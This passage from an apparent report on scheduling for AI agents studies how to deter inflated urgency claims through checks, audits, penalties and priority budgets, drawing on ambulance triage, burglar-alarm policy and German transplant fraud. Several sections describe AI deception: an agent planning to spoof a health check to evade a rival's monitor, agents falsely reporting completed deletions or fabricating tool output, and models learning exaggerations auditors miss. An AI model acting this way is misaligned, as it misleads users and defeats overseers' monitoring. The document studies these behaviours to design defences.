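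Lying doesn't help any of the three agents. When the others are below 6, A gets the slot whatever it reports. Otherwise, the scheduler checks A if it wins. If B's urgency is 4 and it reports 9, the scheduler will check it and refuse it. But B wouldn't get the slot by telling the truth either, so it has no strong reason to be honest, and each lie would use up a check. Ben-Porath and colleagues suggest a remedy. When a check exposes a lie, the scheduler picks another agent at random, checks it and serves it if its report was true. An agent then never does worse by being honest than by lying, and it sometimes does better if the others lie.

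If agents respond to this rule as the theory predicts, every check confirms an honest report. An operator who sees a long run of checks that found no false reports might reasonably consider dropping the checks, but agents would then benefit from lying again.

Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that the rule also gives every agent a reason to make itself harder to check if this could make it the favoured one. Other things being equal, the best choice of favoured agent is the one that is hardest to check, because the giver checks the favoured agent least often. An AI agent could make itself harder to check by keeping poor logs or splitting its work across many systems. An operator who wants a favoured agent should probably choose it on other grounds and refuse priority to any agent that doesn't keep proper records.

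Bayrak, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, call rules of this kind attractive because they are simple and easy to interpret. The proof covers a single item and checks that always reveal the truth. If checks are very slightly unreliable, a rule close to the favoured-agent rule is still nearly the best. If checks reveal nothing, the giver should skip them and choose the candidate with the highest expected value. Ben-Porath and colleagues leave the cases in between unsolved, and most real checkers fall there. Random checks after service and schemes that rely mainly on penalties need different rules.

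### Clinical call-backs in England

England's ambulance services check some emergency calls before an ambulance arrives. Category 2, the second most urgent of four categories, covers suspected heart attacks and strokes but also burns and severe headaches. The national standard for these calls is an average response of 18 minutes, with nine in ten patients reached within 40. Under a scheme usually called Category 2 segmentation, a doctor, nurse or paramedic phones some of these callers to find out whether they need an ambulance.

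The scripted questions produce codes that determine who gets a call-back. A national group of clinicians chose the combinations of symptoms it considered suitable, according to training slides from SECAmb (2025), the ambulance service for the south-east coast. When demand is high, senior staff can agree to add other Category 2 calls. About 40% of Category 2 calls are eligible. During trials in London and the West Midlands, clinicians advised nearly half of the people they called back to use something other than an ambulance, The Independent reported.

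If clinicians had reached every eligible caller and redirected half of them, about a fifth of Category 2 calls would have needed no ambulance. HSJ's *National rollout for triage scheme which cut ambulance journeys* (2023) reports that journeys fell by only 4% during the pilot. One reason for the smaller effect is that ambulances often arrived before the clinician had finished, and officials thought more clinicians would produce a bigger reduction. The 4% may also include journeys for other categories of call, which the scheme didn't affect.

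The services differed in whether the ambulance waited for the check. In London, the South West and the East Midlands, an ambulance left as soon as one was free, and the clinician could cancel it. The West Midlands held back ambulances for some calls for up to 23 minutes so that a clinician could finish the check. Sending the ambulance at once doesn't delay patients, but it wastes some journeys. Holding it back avoids more of those journeys, but a patient who needs an ambulance can wait longer for the check alone than the 18 minutes the standard allows for the whole response. A scheduler for AI agents has the same choice whenever it can interrupt a job. It can start the job at once and stop it if the claim turns out to be false, so that nobody with a true claim is delayed by the check.

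There is little evidence on safety. NHS England told HSJ that the pilot had no adverse incidents, but that covers only incidents that somebody recognised and reported. An MP asked what assessment the government had made of extending the London and West Midlands pilots to the whole country, and the minister replied that it had made none (Department of Health and Social Care, *Ambulance Services*, 2025). By then NHS England had already told services to adopt the scheme.

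The policy has since become firmer. NHS England's *2026/27 ambulance emergency and urgent care service specification* (2025) requires every service to run what it now calls "Category 2 streaming". It also says suitable calls should, where appropriate, be "protected from dispatch" while a clinician reviews them, which is closer to the West Midlands approach than to London's. In April 2026, services dealt with 18.4% of all incidents by telephone alone, according to NHS England's *AQI Statistical Note* (2026). That figure covers every category, so it doesn't show how much Category 2 call-backs contribute.

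The clearest warnings come from calls in the two lowest categories, where clinicians also review cases before an ambulance goes. Patient Safety Learning's *New triage policy implicated in 44 year old's death* describes a West Midlands patient with type 1 diabetes who waited ten hours for a clinical assessment and died. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Philip Ross*, a coroner wrote that SECAmb aimed to review such calls within 90 minutes, had missed that target in this case, and had produced no evidence of generally meeting it. The patients were queuing for the check itself, so nobody could yet say who should go first. A scheduler that makes agents wait for verification needs a time limit, after which it serves the request or passes it to someone who can decide.

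These call-backs correct misclassification; they do not test whether callers are lying. A script, rather than the caller, chose Category 2 and put people with very different needs in the same class. The clinician asks better questions and knows more, but mostly works from the same caller's account. Nearly half were redirected, which shows how much over-triage a second assessment can remove, but not how well it would detect a caller who wanted to deceive.

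### Burglar alarms that police wait to confirm

Police have a similar problem with burglar alarms. In the United States, 94% to 99% of the alarms that police attend are false, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020). Owners enter the wrong code and sensors fail. In one British study, insects set off 30% of the alarms. Hardly any of this is lying, but an owner who gets a free police visit for every alarm has little reason to fix the sensor. Similarly, an agent that can mark any request "urgent" without penalty has little reason to work out when it really needs an answer.

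In December 2000, Salt Lake City began sending police to a burglar alarm only after someone, usually a private guard costing about $35 a visit, had seen signs of a break-in. A confirmed alarm then went to the top of the police queue instead of near the bottom. Police responses to alarms fell from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001 and 350 in 2016. Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* estimates that the change freed 8,482 officer hours in its first year, and says earlier permits, warnings and fines had made only a modest difference.

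The check probably also sped up help for people with a real burglar. Police had taken about 40 minutes on average to reach an alarm, while private guards typically take 6 to 15 minutes. When so many claims are false, people who rank them learn to discount them all, and a reliable check lets them take the true ones seriously again.

Other cities had less consistent results. Blackstone and colleagues collected figures from those that could supply them.

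| City | False alarms in the year before | False alarms in the second year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee | 16,343 | 530 | −97% |
| Salt Lake City | 9,439 | 803 | −92% |
| Burien | 1,041 | 119 | −89% |
| Dallas | 57,307 | 31,358 (first year) | −45% |
| Breckenridge | 738 | 562 | −24% |
| Lakewood | 7,111 | 5,979 | −16% |
| Aurora | 14,311 | 13,180 | −8% |
| Broomfield | 2,508 | 2,334 | −7% |

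Alarm calls typically fall by around 90% in cities that adopt the policy, according to a guide from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, but only three of these eight cities came close. Weak enforcement most likely explains the small changes. A senior officer in Broomfield told Blackstone and colleagues that police there could still choose to attend unconfirmed alarms when they weren't busy, and that the city rarely fined anyone. Owners who could still get a visit without evidence had little reason to pay for a guard. A scheduler that lets unverified claims through whenever the queue is short may also teach its agents that they can get resources without evidence.

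Critics of the policy feared that burglars would take advantage. Salt Lake City recorded 2,169 burglaries in 2000 and 2,512 in 2002, but the number later fell, to 1,727 in 2016. Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted mix of similar cities that hadn't changed their rules, and estimated that it had 26% fewer burglaries than it would otherwise have had, though they don't claim that the policy caused this. The average response time for the most serious calls fell from about 12 minutes in 2000 to five and a half in 2002. Most of that drop came in the second year, although alarm calls had fallen at once, so something else may have contributed. The evidence gives little support to the critics' fear, but it doesn't establish that the policy prevents crime.

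Since October 2024, Seattle's police have sent officers to calls from alarm companies only when there is supporting evidence such as video, audio or an eyewitness, according to the City of Seattle's *Alarm System Monitoring*. Alarm companies have continued to object. The head of one company told FOX 13 Seattle that the industry couldn't upgrade 65,000 alarm systems before the deadline. In a campaign, VoterVoice's *Act before it is too late in Seattle!*, the industry asked residents whether they wanted to risk being among the 4% whose alarm is real. That is a fair question, because 4% of Seattle's approximately 13,000 alarm calls a year is roughly 500 real incidents, and some of those owners will have no camera or guard.

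Making requesters prove their own claims saves the scheduler money, but it disadvantages those who can't afford the proof. Salt Lake City issued 62% fewer new alarm permits in the five years after the change than in the five years before. Agents from a small company with poor logging could be in the same position, since their requests might be just as urgent as a large company's but much harder to prove.

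Both cities also made an exception for panic buttons, which a person has to press. In Salt Lake City, the police still respond to panic, robbery and duress alarms without confirmation, although 99% of those are also false. Owners could have switched to the exempt alarms, but total police responses kept falling, which suggests that few did. An AI agent that learns which label avoids the check might switch to it more readily than these owners did.

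### What a checker can look at

An AI agent's request often leaves better evidence than an alarm or a telephone call. A checker can open the ticket, the task's record in a tracking system, to see who set the deadline and whether it changed after the agent joined the queue. The agent's logs show whether it has other work it could do while it waits, and what happened to the last result it called urgent. If the agent took four hours to open that result, a new claim that it can't wait ten minutes deserves a closer look.

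The checker can also ask the person who set the task. That person is often the best source, but asking them takes the most effort, and they aren't neutral because they also benefit from a faster result. Answers to "What will you do with this, and when?" are harder to inflate than answers to "Is this urgent?", and the checker can compare them with a calendar. It makes sense to ask only when the records don't settle a claim. Similarly, clinicians in English ambulance services first review a call quickly to see whether it suits a full telephone assessment, and only some calls go on to one.

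The agent must not be able to alter the records used to check its claim, just as it must not be able to alter the facts in a fixed priority rule. In the server program conflict described earlier, Anthropic quotes an agent running on Opus 4.6 that planned to make its Rust server identify itself as the TypeScript version in a health check, so that a rival's monitoring program would leave it alone. A checker that relied on that health check would have accepted the false identification.

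Having a second language model judge whether the first one's justification is convincing is fast and inexpensive, but if the second model sees only the justification, it has no more evidence than the scheduler had. A language model can invent a plausible emergency as easily as it can write the word "urgent". If both agents run on the same model, the checker may also be inclined to accept the kind of justification the first agent tends to produce.

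Anthropic tested how well models cope with an unreliable source. A listener agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions about a world it couldn't see, such as which of two routes to take. It received reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. The scouts' areas overlapped, so a false report would eventually contradict an honest one. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

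As the bad scout lied more often, accuracy on the routes stayed near 85% for Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for the Sonnet models. Newer models generally did better. The test was easier than judging an urgency claim in that the listener could compare the liar with three honest scouts, while a model reading a single agent's plea has no such comparison. But the test was harder in that an operator can tell a model checking an urgency claim that the agent gains from a "yes". Anthropic found that all its models understand in the abstract that sources have their own interests but don't act on this unprompted, so a clear warning might help.

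Making a checker more suspicious can lead it to reject true claims. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts favouring the right one were spread among individual agents. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups on other models only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Sometimes agents didn't mention what only they knew, and sometimes they mentioned it but didn't press it. Anthropic notes that this failure is the opposite of believing a liar, so simply making agents more or less sceptical fixes one problem and worsens the other. A genuinely urgent request may depend on something only one agent has noticed, and a checker told to distrust unsupported claims is likely to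 reject it.

A checker with more evidence avoids this trade-off because it can catch more false claims without rejecting more true ones. An operator should measure both kinds of error before relying on any checker. The operator can estimate the share of false claims that get through by submitting routine requests with invented emergencies, then compare that share with the 26% at which deterrence fails in the ten-agent example.

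Wrongly rejected requests are harder to count, because somebody has to track what happens after the refusal. *Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* examines calls to England's non-emergency health line that were reassessed by clinicians, mostly nurses. The researchers linked the call records to hospital data to find patients who went to an emergency department or were admitted within 24 hours, including those whose urgency the clinician had lowered. For AI agents, the equivalent would be to check whether a rejected request later missed its deadline or led to an outage.

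## Auditing claims afterwards and penalising false ones

An *audit* checks a sample of urgency claims after the scheduler has granted or refused the resource. Auditing takes less work than checking every claim beforehand and doesn't delay requests, but it can't return a slot that has gone to the wrong request. It prevents inflation only if agents, or the operators behind them, expect to lose more from a false claim than they gain.

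### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose auditors examine each "urgent" claim with probability $p$, and an agent that made a false one loses $F$. If the lie gains the agent $g$, it doesn't pay as long as

$$pF > g.$$

In the ten-agent example, an agent with a routine request gains 1.45 units on average by calling it urgent while the others are honest. The penalty has to exceed 14.5 units if auditors examine 10% of claims, or 2.9 units if they examine half. Ten honest agents together make about two urgent claims an hour, so a 10% rate means about one audit every five hours. Checking every urgent claim before service would require ten times as many checks.

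The gain of 1.45 is an average over busy and quiet hours, but an agent that can see the queue can choose when to lie. It gains most when exactly three of the other nine agents have said "urgent", because lying then raises its chance of an early slot from one in seven to certainty. That is worth 1.71 units, so at a 10% audit rate the penalty must exceed 17.1. Hiding the other agents' labels slightly lowers the penalty needed to deter lying.

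Auditors also miss lies. If they recognise a false claim with probability $s$, the condition becomes

$$psF > g.$$

If auditors recognise only half of the false claims they examine, the penalty must be above 29 units instead of 14.5. An operator can't estimate this share, $s$, from the audit results alone, because a lie that an auditor missed looks like an honest claim. To estimate it, the operator has to plant some false claims and count how many the auditors find.

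In practice, the largest penalty a scheduler can impose sets a minimum audit rate, because the formula requires larger penalties when audits are rarer. At one audit per thousand claims, the penalty would have to exceed 1,450 units. That is more than an honest agent gets from early service in 600 hours, and few schedulers could take that much from an agent.

### When honest agents pay the penalty

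A very large penalty can hurt honest agents, because auditors often can't tell who lied and may see only whether the request turned out to be urgent. Suppose an agent thinks its request is urgent with probability $q$. The "urgent" label raises its chance of an early slot by 72.5 percentage points, which is worth $1.45 + 5.8q$ units on average. If auditors penalise every audited claim that proves to be routine, the agent expects to lose $pF(1-q)$. The table shows how sure the agent has to be for the label to be worth using at a 10% audit rate.

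| Penalty, units | Agent says "urgent" if the chance of urgency is above |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.7% |
| 22.6 | 10% |
| 30 | 18% |
| 145 | 64% |

A penalty of 15 units deters only agents that are almost certain their request is routine. At 145 units, an agent with an even chance of a real emergency labels its request routine and usually waits. The size of the penalty therefore determines how likely an emergency must be before an agent claims urgency. An operator that wants "urgent" to mean at least a 10% chance of a real emergency would need a penalty of about 22.6 units. Raising that tenfold as a precaution would suppress many claims that ought to go first.

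Fines for false burglar alarms have this problem, since hardly any owners are lying. If 98% of alarms are false and a city charged $50 for each false one, owners would pay $2,450 in fines for every real burglary they reported. Some would probably switch their alarms off. Fining someone for an honest error makes sense if they could have prevented it, for example by repairing a sensor. Even so, Salt Lake City's police said that permits, warnings and fines had made only a modest difference. A fine makes less sense for someone who calls an ambulance about a pain that proves harmless. Laws against hoax emergency calls generally depend on whether the caller knew the report was false.

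Auditors of AI agents can apply a similar test. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studies customer-service agents whose employer would rather not pay what a customer is owed. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the same model a neutral question about what the customer is entitled to under the policy. They count a later denial as a lie only if the model answered correctly. To audit an urgency claim, an operator could give a copy of the agent the same information, with nothing at stake, and ask how much would be lost by waiting. The operator would then penalise only claims well above the copy's answer. This audit would miss an agent that habitually exaggerates, because its copy would exaggerate too.

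### False dialysis reports in German hospitals

The best-documented human case of priority inflation is in liver transplantation. Germany ranks most patients who need a liver by their MELD score, which uses three blood values to estimate the risk of dying within three months. One of these is creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove. Dialysis also removes it, which would make a very ill patient look healthier, so the formula ignores the measured value if the patient has had at least two dialyses in the past week. According to *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics*, it uses 4.0 milligrams per decilitre instead. For a patient with a normal value of 1.0, that adds about 13 points on a scale from 6 to 40. A doctor could therefore move a patient far up the list by reporting dialysis that never took place.

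In 2012 the public learned that doctors in Göttingen had submitted false data about their transplant patients. *Volume and outcome relation in German liver transplant centers* describes such manipulations as "indicating higher than actual urgency". Until then there had been little to deter them. Auditors could not make unannounced visits to every transplant centre until August 2012, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Vertrauen schaffen durch Transparenz* (2015). Giving false data to Eurotransplant, which allocates the organs, became a crime in 2013.

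The audit that followed covered all 24 German liver programmes. Surgeons had transplanted 2,303 livers from deceased donors in 2010 and 2011, and the auditors read the files of 1,180 recipients. *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2014), the government's answer to questions in parliament, describes the method. Eurotransplant first marked patients whom a hospital had reported as needing dialysis although their creatinine was normal. At the hospital, the auditors looked for a dialysis log or bill showing that the treatment had happened, then for a medical reason for it. If a sample contained repeated violations that suggested deliberate false reports, they read more files. Coverage ranged from 10% of transplants in Berlin to all of them in Rostock.

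Bills are good evidence because the hospital produces them for another purpose, and a doctor who reports a dialysis that never happened would also have to falsify the accounts. The hospitals got only a day's notice, but an AI agent could rewrite any records it can access in much less time.

The auditors found signs of systematic false reporting at four centres. BRF, a Belgian broadcaster, reported 79 violations in Göttingen, 76 in Leipzig, 38 in Munich and 25 in Münster. Saxony's medical chamber (Sächsische Landesärztekammer) counts 72 in Leipzig. Of these, 38 were reports of dialyses that had not taken place, and 34 were altered data about tumours or how long patients with alcohol problems had been abstinent. We can't tell from these figures how common such lies were across Germany, because the auditors looked hardest where they had already found some.

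Fourteen centres objected to their draft reports. Münster's hospital disputed 16 of its 25 violations, arguing that the rules were unclear. It commissioned a legal opinion, published by Universität Münster, on whether it had been right to report a combined liver and kidney treatment as dialysis. The auditors accepted this only if the patient's kidneys were also failing. They later admitted that they had wrongly found no violation over a similar treatment in Munich. A doctor who reports a real treatment under a disputed heading may not be lying, unlike one who invents a dialysis. Auditors of AI agents will have the same difficulty with a phrase such as "production outage" unless somebody defines it before the first penalty.

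The reforms also made it harder for one doctor to lie. They included a standing conference of doctors from different specialties, which decides who goes on the waiting list (Verrel, 2013). Requiring a second person's signature helps if that person can see the evidence and would refuse to sign something false. Two agents that run on the same model and read the same summary would be a poor substitute for that check.

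### What later audits found

Auditors still visit every centre at least once every three years. Their most recent report, the Bundesärztekammer's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024/2025*, covers 58 programmes across all organs. It includes the files of 914 patients, about a quarter of the programmes' transplants in the periods under review, and its tables list no violations.

That zero in the tables covers only manipulation or systematic breaches that the auditors reported to prosecutors. According to the text of the report, only half of the heart centres had registered their patients mostly according to the rules. Others had defects, some of them serious, in their requests for "high urgency" status. At one centre, the auditors feared that the breaches might have given it an advantage over centres that obeyed the rules, and they extended the inspection to later years. An operator that counts only proven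 lies could likewise report zero inflation while agents routinely stretch the criteria.

Small samples also miss many false claims. In Heidelberg, the auditors read 10 of 232 kidney files. If 12 of the 232 had been false, a random sample of ten would have contained none of them 58% of the time. Such a sample can still deter lying if the penalty is a criminal conviction, but it is a poor guide to how many lies there were. The audits are slow too. Most of the transplants in the latest report took place between 2019 and 2021.

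It is hard to tell how much the penalties contributed to the improvement, because Germany introduced inspections, joint decisions, a confidential reporting office and the new criminal offence within about a year. Doctors had also seen colleagues go to court. In Bundesärztekammer's *Jahresbericht 2017/2018 der Prüfungskommission und der Überwachungskommission* (2018), the head of the auditing body said there had been a real change in the centres' structure and culture, but he was judging his own organisation's work. The inspections were fairly cheap. The auditors were volunteers, and the office that organises the inspections and supports related bodies expected to spend about €1 million in 2014.

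The scandal may also have reduced the supply of organs. The number of donors fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 1,046 in 2012, according to figures that Hauss published for Saxony's medical chamber. The news broke in the middle of 2012, so we can't be certain that it explains the whole year's fall. But if it discouraged donors, the false reports harmed patients at every centre, as well as those who lost their places because of them.

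### Removing the gain instead of punishing the lie

All of these penalties require auditors to decide that somebody lied. Zhou and colleagues propose a rule that avoids this by adjusting every agent's payoff so that it is highest for an honest report. The rule is meant for platforms that use the contributions of the most confident agents, as the one in their search experiment did.

The accuracy score in that experiment wasn't enough by itself, because a small exaggeration costs little and can win a whole place. If the place is worth $b$, the score has weight $\eta$ and the agent has to exaggerate by $d$ to be chosen, the lie pays whenever

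$$b > \eta d^2.$$

If a place is worth 1 and the penalty weight is 100, an agent still gains from exaggerating by less than 0.1. To deter exaggerations larger than 0.01, the weight would have to be 10,000.

In the first step of the remedy, the platform subtracts from each chosen agent's payoff exactly what being chosen is worth to that agent. Being chosen then brings no net gain, and the agent can improve its payoff only by being accurate. Zhou and colleagues credit this idea of subtracting the benefit to earlier work by Craig Boutilier.

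To score accuracy, the platform has to know which contributions were relevant. Checking all of them may be impractical, so it audits each one with a fixed probability $\varepsilon$ and divides the audited payoff by $\varepsilon$. If it audits 10%, each audited score is multiplied by ten and unaudited contributions score zero, so an agent expects the same payoff as if the platform audited everything. The platform has to audit rejected contributions at the same rate, whatever the agent reported. Otherwise, agents could choose their reports to attract or avoid an audit.

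The last part, which the simpler version leaves out, is the "pivot charge". A chosen agent pays for the value that the others lose because it took a place, measured by their own reports. In return, it gets credit for the value of its own contribution if an audit finds it relevant. The whole adjustment to an agent's payoff is

$$T = -G + \frac{z}{\varepsilon}\bigl[xy + \eta S(r,y)\bigr] - c.$$

Here $G$ is the benefit of being chosen, $z$ is 1 if the platform audits the agent and 0 otherwise, and $x$ is the value of the agent's place. The outcome $y$ is 1 if the contribution was relevant and 0 if it wasn't, $S$ is the accuracy score for the report $r$, and $c$ is the pivot charge.

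Suppose a place has a value of 1, a rival holds the last place with a report of 0.50, and an agent privately believes 0.45. The agent can take the place by reporting 0.51. If the accuracy score has a weight of 1, this lowers the agent's expected score by only 0.0036. The agent also incurs a pivot charge of 0.50 and expects a credit of 0.45, so it loses another 0.05. The charge therefore raises the expected loss from the lie to 0.0536, about 15 times what it would be otherwise.

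### Results with the payoffs laid out

Zhou and colleagues tested both versions on models that could look up the expected payoff of every report they might make. The table compares both versions with the accuracy score alone. Distortion is the average gap between an agent's report and its original estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Average distortion | Agents below the cutoff that moved above it | Queries with the honest allocation |
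|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Benefit subtracted | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Benefit subtracted, with pivot charge | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both rules removed nearly all of the inflation. The simpler rule did better on two of the three measures, probably because its payoffs are easier to follow. Models chose the report with the best payoff 93.7% of the time under the simpler rule and 86.7% under the full one. The pivot charge is more useful when agents calculate imprecisely. When the researchers had a program choose the reports and added errors to its payoff estimates, the errors changed the allocation in 18.6% of cases without the charge and 11.2% with it.

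However, the lookup table probably accounts for much of the low distortion. Without a table, and with nothing at stake, the same models' second answers differed from their first by 0.185 on average. A distortion of 0.007 is far below that variation, so the models were evidently reading the best report off the table instead of judging their confidence afresh. The experiment shows that models will follow honest incentives when someone calculates the payoffs for them. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether describing either remedy would be enough.

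The platform also has to know how much each agent benefits from a place. The honest allocation survived in every case when the assumed benefit was exact. When the true benefit differed from it by 5%, the allocation survived in 46.5% of cases with the pivot charge and about 15% without it. This is a serious obstacle for an urgency queue. In the ten-agent example, early service is worth 10 units to an agent with an urgent request and 2 units to one with a routine request. The scheduler can't subtract the right amount without knowing which kind of request it is, and that is the information the report is supposed to provide.

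The method fits better where the platform creates the benefit, for example by paying a fixed credit for each contribution it uses. It also needs an outcome that an auditor can check afterwards, whichever agent won. Nobody can observe what a served request would have lost by waiting, but an agent could instead report the probability of an event, such as a server still failing in an hour, provided that being served first doesn't change whether the event happens.

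The proof also assumes that agents value the adjustment in the same units as the benefit, care only about the current round and are indifferent to risk. The last assumption matters when audits are rare. At a 10% audit rate, the payoffs varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full audits, and in more than half of the rounds the platform audited nobody. The proof doesn't cover agents that collude, and the platform might pay out more than it collects.

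### Execution logs as evidence

An AI agent leaves a much fuller record than a hospital patient does, because its system can log every command and reply. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such logs expose false reports. Nine models carried out simulated errands in email, shopping and payment apps. Each of the 477 variants put the agent under some pressure. For example, a notice might appear to come from someone in authority, or the agent might run out of permitted queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash, acting as an automated auditor, then compared what each agent told its user with what had happened.

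The audit has two stages. The auditing model first collects the agent's claims, what the tools returned and anything the agent disclosed, with an exact quotation and a turn number for each. A program rejects quotations that don't appear in the record. The model then judges from this extract, without the full log, whether the agent misled its user. It has to take the order of events into account. If an agent runs a command in turn 7, it can't know the result before turn 8, so a wrong claim in turn 7 doesn't prove that the agent concealed what it knew.

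A failed task doesn't count as deception if the agent admits the failure, and neither does a false statement that the agent corrects before the end. The auditor repeats the whole process three times, and at least two verdicts must agree. Split verdicts go on a list for human review. A missing or badly truncated log counts as unavailable, not as proof of honesty.

The rate of misleading reports ranged from 0 in 472 decided cases for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 1.7%, although the auditor reached no clear verdict on 15% of its runs. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. In another, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote a message containing what looked like output from a shopping site, with return numbers, but the real log contained only errors. An auditor should therefore accept only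 the system's records as evidence, not an agent's own account.

The same method could audit urgency claims, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test that. The log would have to record what the agent knew when it chose the label and what it learned while it waited. An auditor could then catch an agent that kept an "urgent" label after learning its deadline had moved.

The automated auditor's error rate is unclear. It was told which kind of pressure each case involved, and the same model, when tested as an agent, misled its user in 16.5% of its own decided cases. An operator should have people review a sample of the auditor's verdicts, including some that cleared the agent, before basing penalties on them.

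Zhang and colleagues also tried a cheaper way to screen transcripts, which was to run them through an open model and train a simple classifier on the model's internal activity. When set to raise a false alarm on 2% of innocuous turns, the classifier caught 57% of the runs that contained an outright false claim. Runs averaged about 16 turns, so if false alarms occurred independently on each turn, it would flag more than a quarter of honest runs. It could help auditors choose some of the cases to examine, but it is not nearly accurate enough to be the sole basis for a penalty.

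### What a penalty means for an AI agent

An AI agent can't be fined like a hospital or imprisoned like a doctor. It owns nothing, and it may have stopped running before anyone audits its claim. The most direct substitute is to fine the operator, who chooses the model and writes the instructions. But the operator also stands to gain from the false claim, so it may only pretend to disapprove unless the fine exceeds that gain.

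The agent itself responds to a penalty only if it knows about it and has a reason to care, such as an instruction to protect its operator's future access to the queue. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, models chose truthful reports much less often when they had only a description of the audit policy than when they could see what each report would earn them. It is therefore better to tell agents that "one in ten urgent claims is audited, and your operator loses 15 units for each false one" than to warn them that abuse has consequences.

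A scheduler that can't charge agents can instead suspend their use of the "urgent" label. In the ten-agent example, the label is worth 7.25 units to an agent with an urgent request. An honest agent has such a request in a fifth of all hours, so it loses an average of 1.45 units for each hour of suspension, which equals the gain from one lie. At a 10% audit rate, a suspension of more than ten hours is therefore enough to deter lying.

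But suspensions also hurt the pool. In ten hours, the suspended agent will have two urgent requests on average, and these will usually wait while routine ones go first. The pool loses about 10.5 units, roughly 20 times what it loses from a single lie when everyone else is honest. A charge avoids this loss because the agent can still report a real emergency. Suspensions are worthwhile only if the threat deters false claims and the scheduler rarely has to carry it out, so wrongful verdicts are especially harmful.

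Lowering an agent's standing is a milder penalty. After one false claim, the scheduler could audit half of the agent's urgent claims instead of a tenth, much as the German auditors read more files where they had found violations. At that audit rate, a penalty of 2.9 units deters the next lie. The agent can still get help quickly when it needs it.

A company that trains its own agents can also train them on audit results. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*, fine-tuning models towards honesty made them lie less often when they had an incentive to lie. Fine-tuning on grades for deception didn't make lies more frequent under the incentive, but it made lies more likely to succeed in the control conversations, where there was no incentive. Training against audits carries a similar risk, because a model may learn to use a kind of exaggeration that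 auditors reliably miss.

None of these penalties works on an agent that can come back under a new name. If registering a new agent is free and it starts with full privileges, the operator can discard the old one and its record, so a ten-hour suspension is no deterrent. The scheduler could withhold the "urgent" label from every new agent for at least its first ten hours, so that changing names would be no faster than serving the suspension, but this would also delay newcomers with real emergencies. Keeping the record under the operator's account avoids that delay, because a company's new agents inherit its history. The operator must then lose at least as much by opening another account as by accepting the penalty.

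## Giving each agent a limited budget of priority

Audits and penalties work only if somebody can tell which claims were false. A *priority budget* avoids that problem by giving each requester a fixed allowance of high-priority claims, or of credits that buy priority, to ration over time. An agent that calls a routine request urgent today has one fewer claim to use later, so exaggerating hurts it even if nobody catches it. The agent also has to choose which of its own requests matter most, rather than say whether they matter more than other agents' requests, and it has little reason to rank its own requests wrongly on purpose.

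### Ten flags for fifty requests

Suppose each agent in the ten-agent example gets ten "urgent" flags to use over 50 hours. In that time it will make 50 requests, of which ten are urgent on average. The scheduler serves flagged requests first, without checking whether they are urgent.

If the other agents are honest, a flag is worth 1.45 units on a routine request and 7.25 units on an urgent one. An agent that saves a flag may gain 7.25 units on a later urgent request, and if none comes, it can still gain 1.45 on a later routine one. It therefore loses nothing by saving a flag as long as it has more requests left than flags. Its best plan is to flag only urgent requests until it has as many flags as requests left, and then to flag everything. This assumes that the agent will still be running at the end of the period and that the queue is about equally busy throughout.

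Even when every agent follows this plan, some errors occur because the number of urgent requests varies by chance. An agent may have 13 in one period and seven in the next. On average, 1.1 urgent requests per period get no flag, and 1.1 flags are left over for routine requests. If those errors fall evenly across the period, the four early slots are worth about 22.4 units an hour. The flags therefore recover about 86% of the value lost when every agent inflates its claims, without anyone having to check a claim.

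The average shortfall for $n$ requests, each urgent with probability $p$, is roughly

$$0.4\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

when the agent has $np$ flags. It grows more slowly than the number of requests, so a longer period leaves a smaller share of urgent requests without a flag.

| Requests in the period | Flags | Urgent requests without a flag | Share of urgent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.5 | 24% |
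| 50 | 10 | 1.1 | 11% |
| 200 | 40 | 2.3 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 5.0 | 2.5% |

The drawback of a long period is that an agent that runs out of flags early has to wait longer for more. A bigger budget also reduces the shortfall. With 13 flags for 50 requests, on average only 0.2 urgent requests go without a flag, but the agent has 3.2 flags left over and will use them on routine work.

Agents run shorter of flags when urgent needs strike many of them at once, for example because a cloud provider has an outage. Suppose that half of all periods are calm, with 10% of requests urgent, and half are bad, with 30% urgent. Each agent still has ten urgent requests on average, but the average shortfall rises to 2.5 flags, and in a bad period it is 5.1. A longer period now helps only if it covers both calm and bad spells. Pooling 100 flags perfectly would cut the total shortfall of ten agents with independent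 needs from 11.2 flags to 3.6, but in a bad period no agent has flags to lend. And when all ten agents honestly flag a request in the same hour, the scheduler can't tell which four to serve.

### The theorem behind the quota

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, proved that quotas of this kind work for a very wide class of decisions. In one of their examples, two people vote between two options, and each may care a little or a lot about the result. If a tie went to whoever claimed to care more, both would claim to care a lot. But if they face two such votes, and each can claim to care a lot about only one, each will name the vote that matters more to them.

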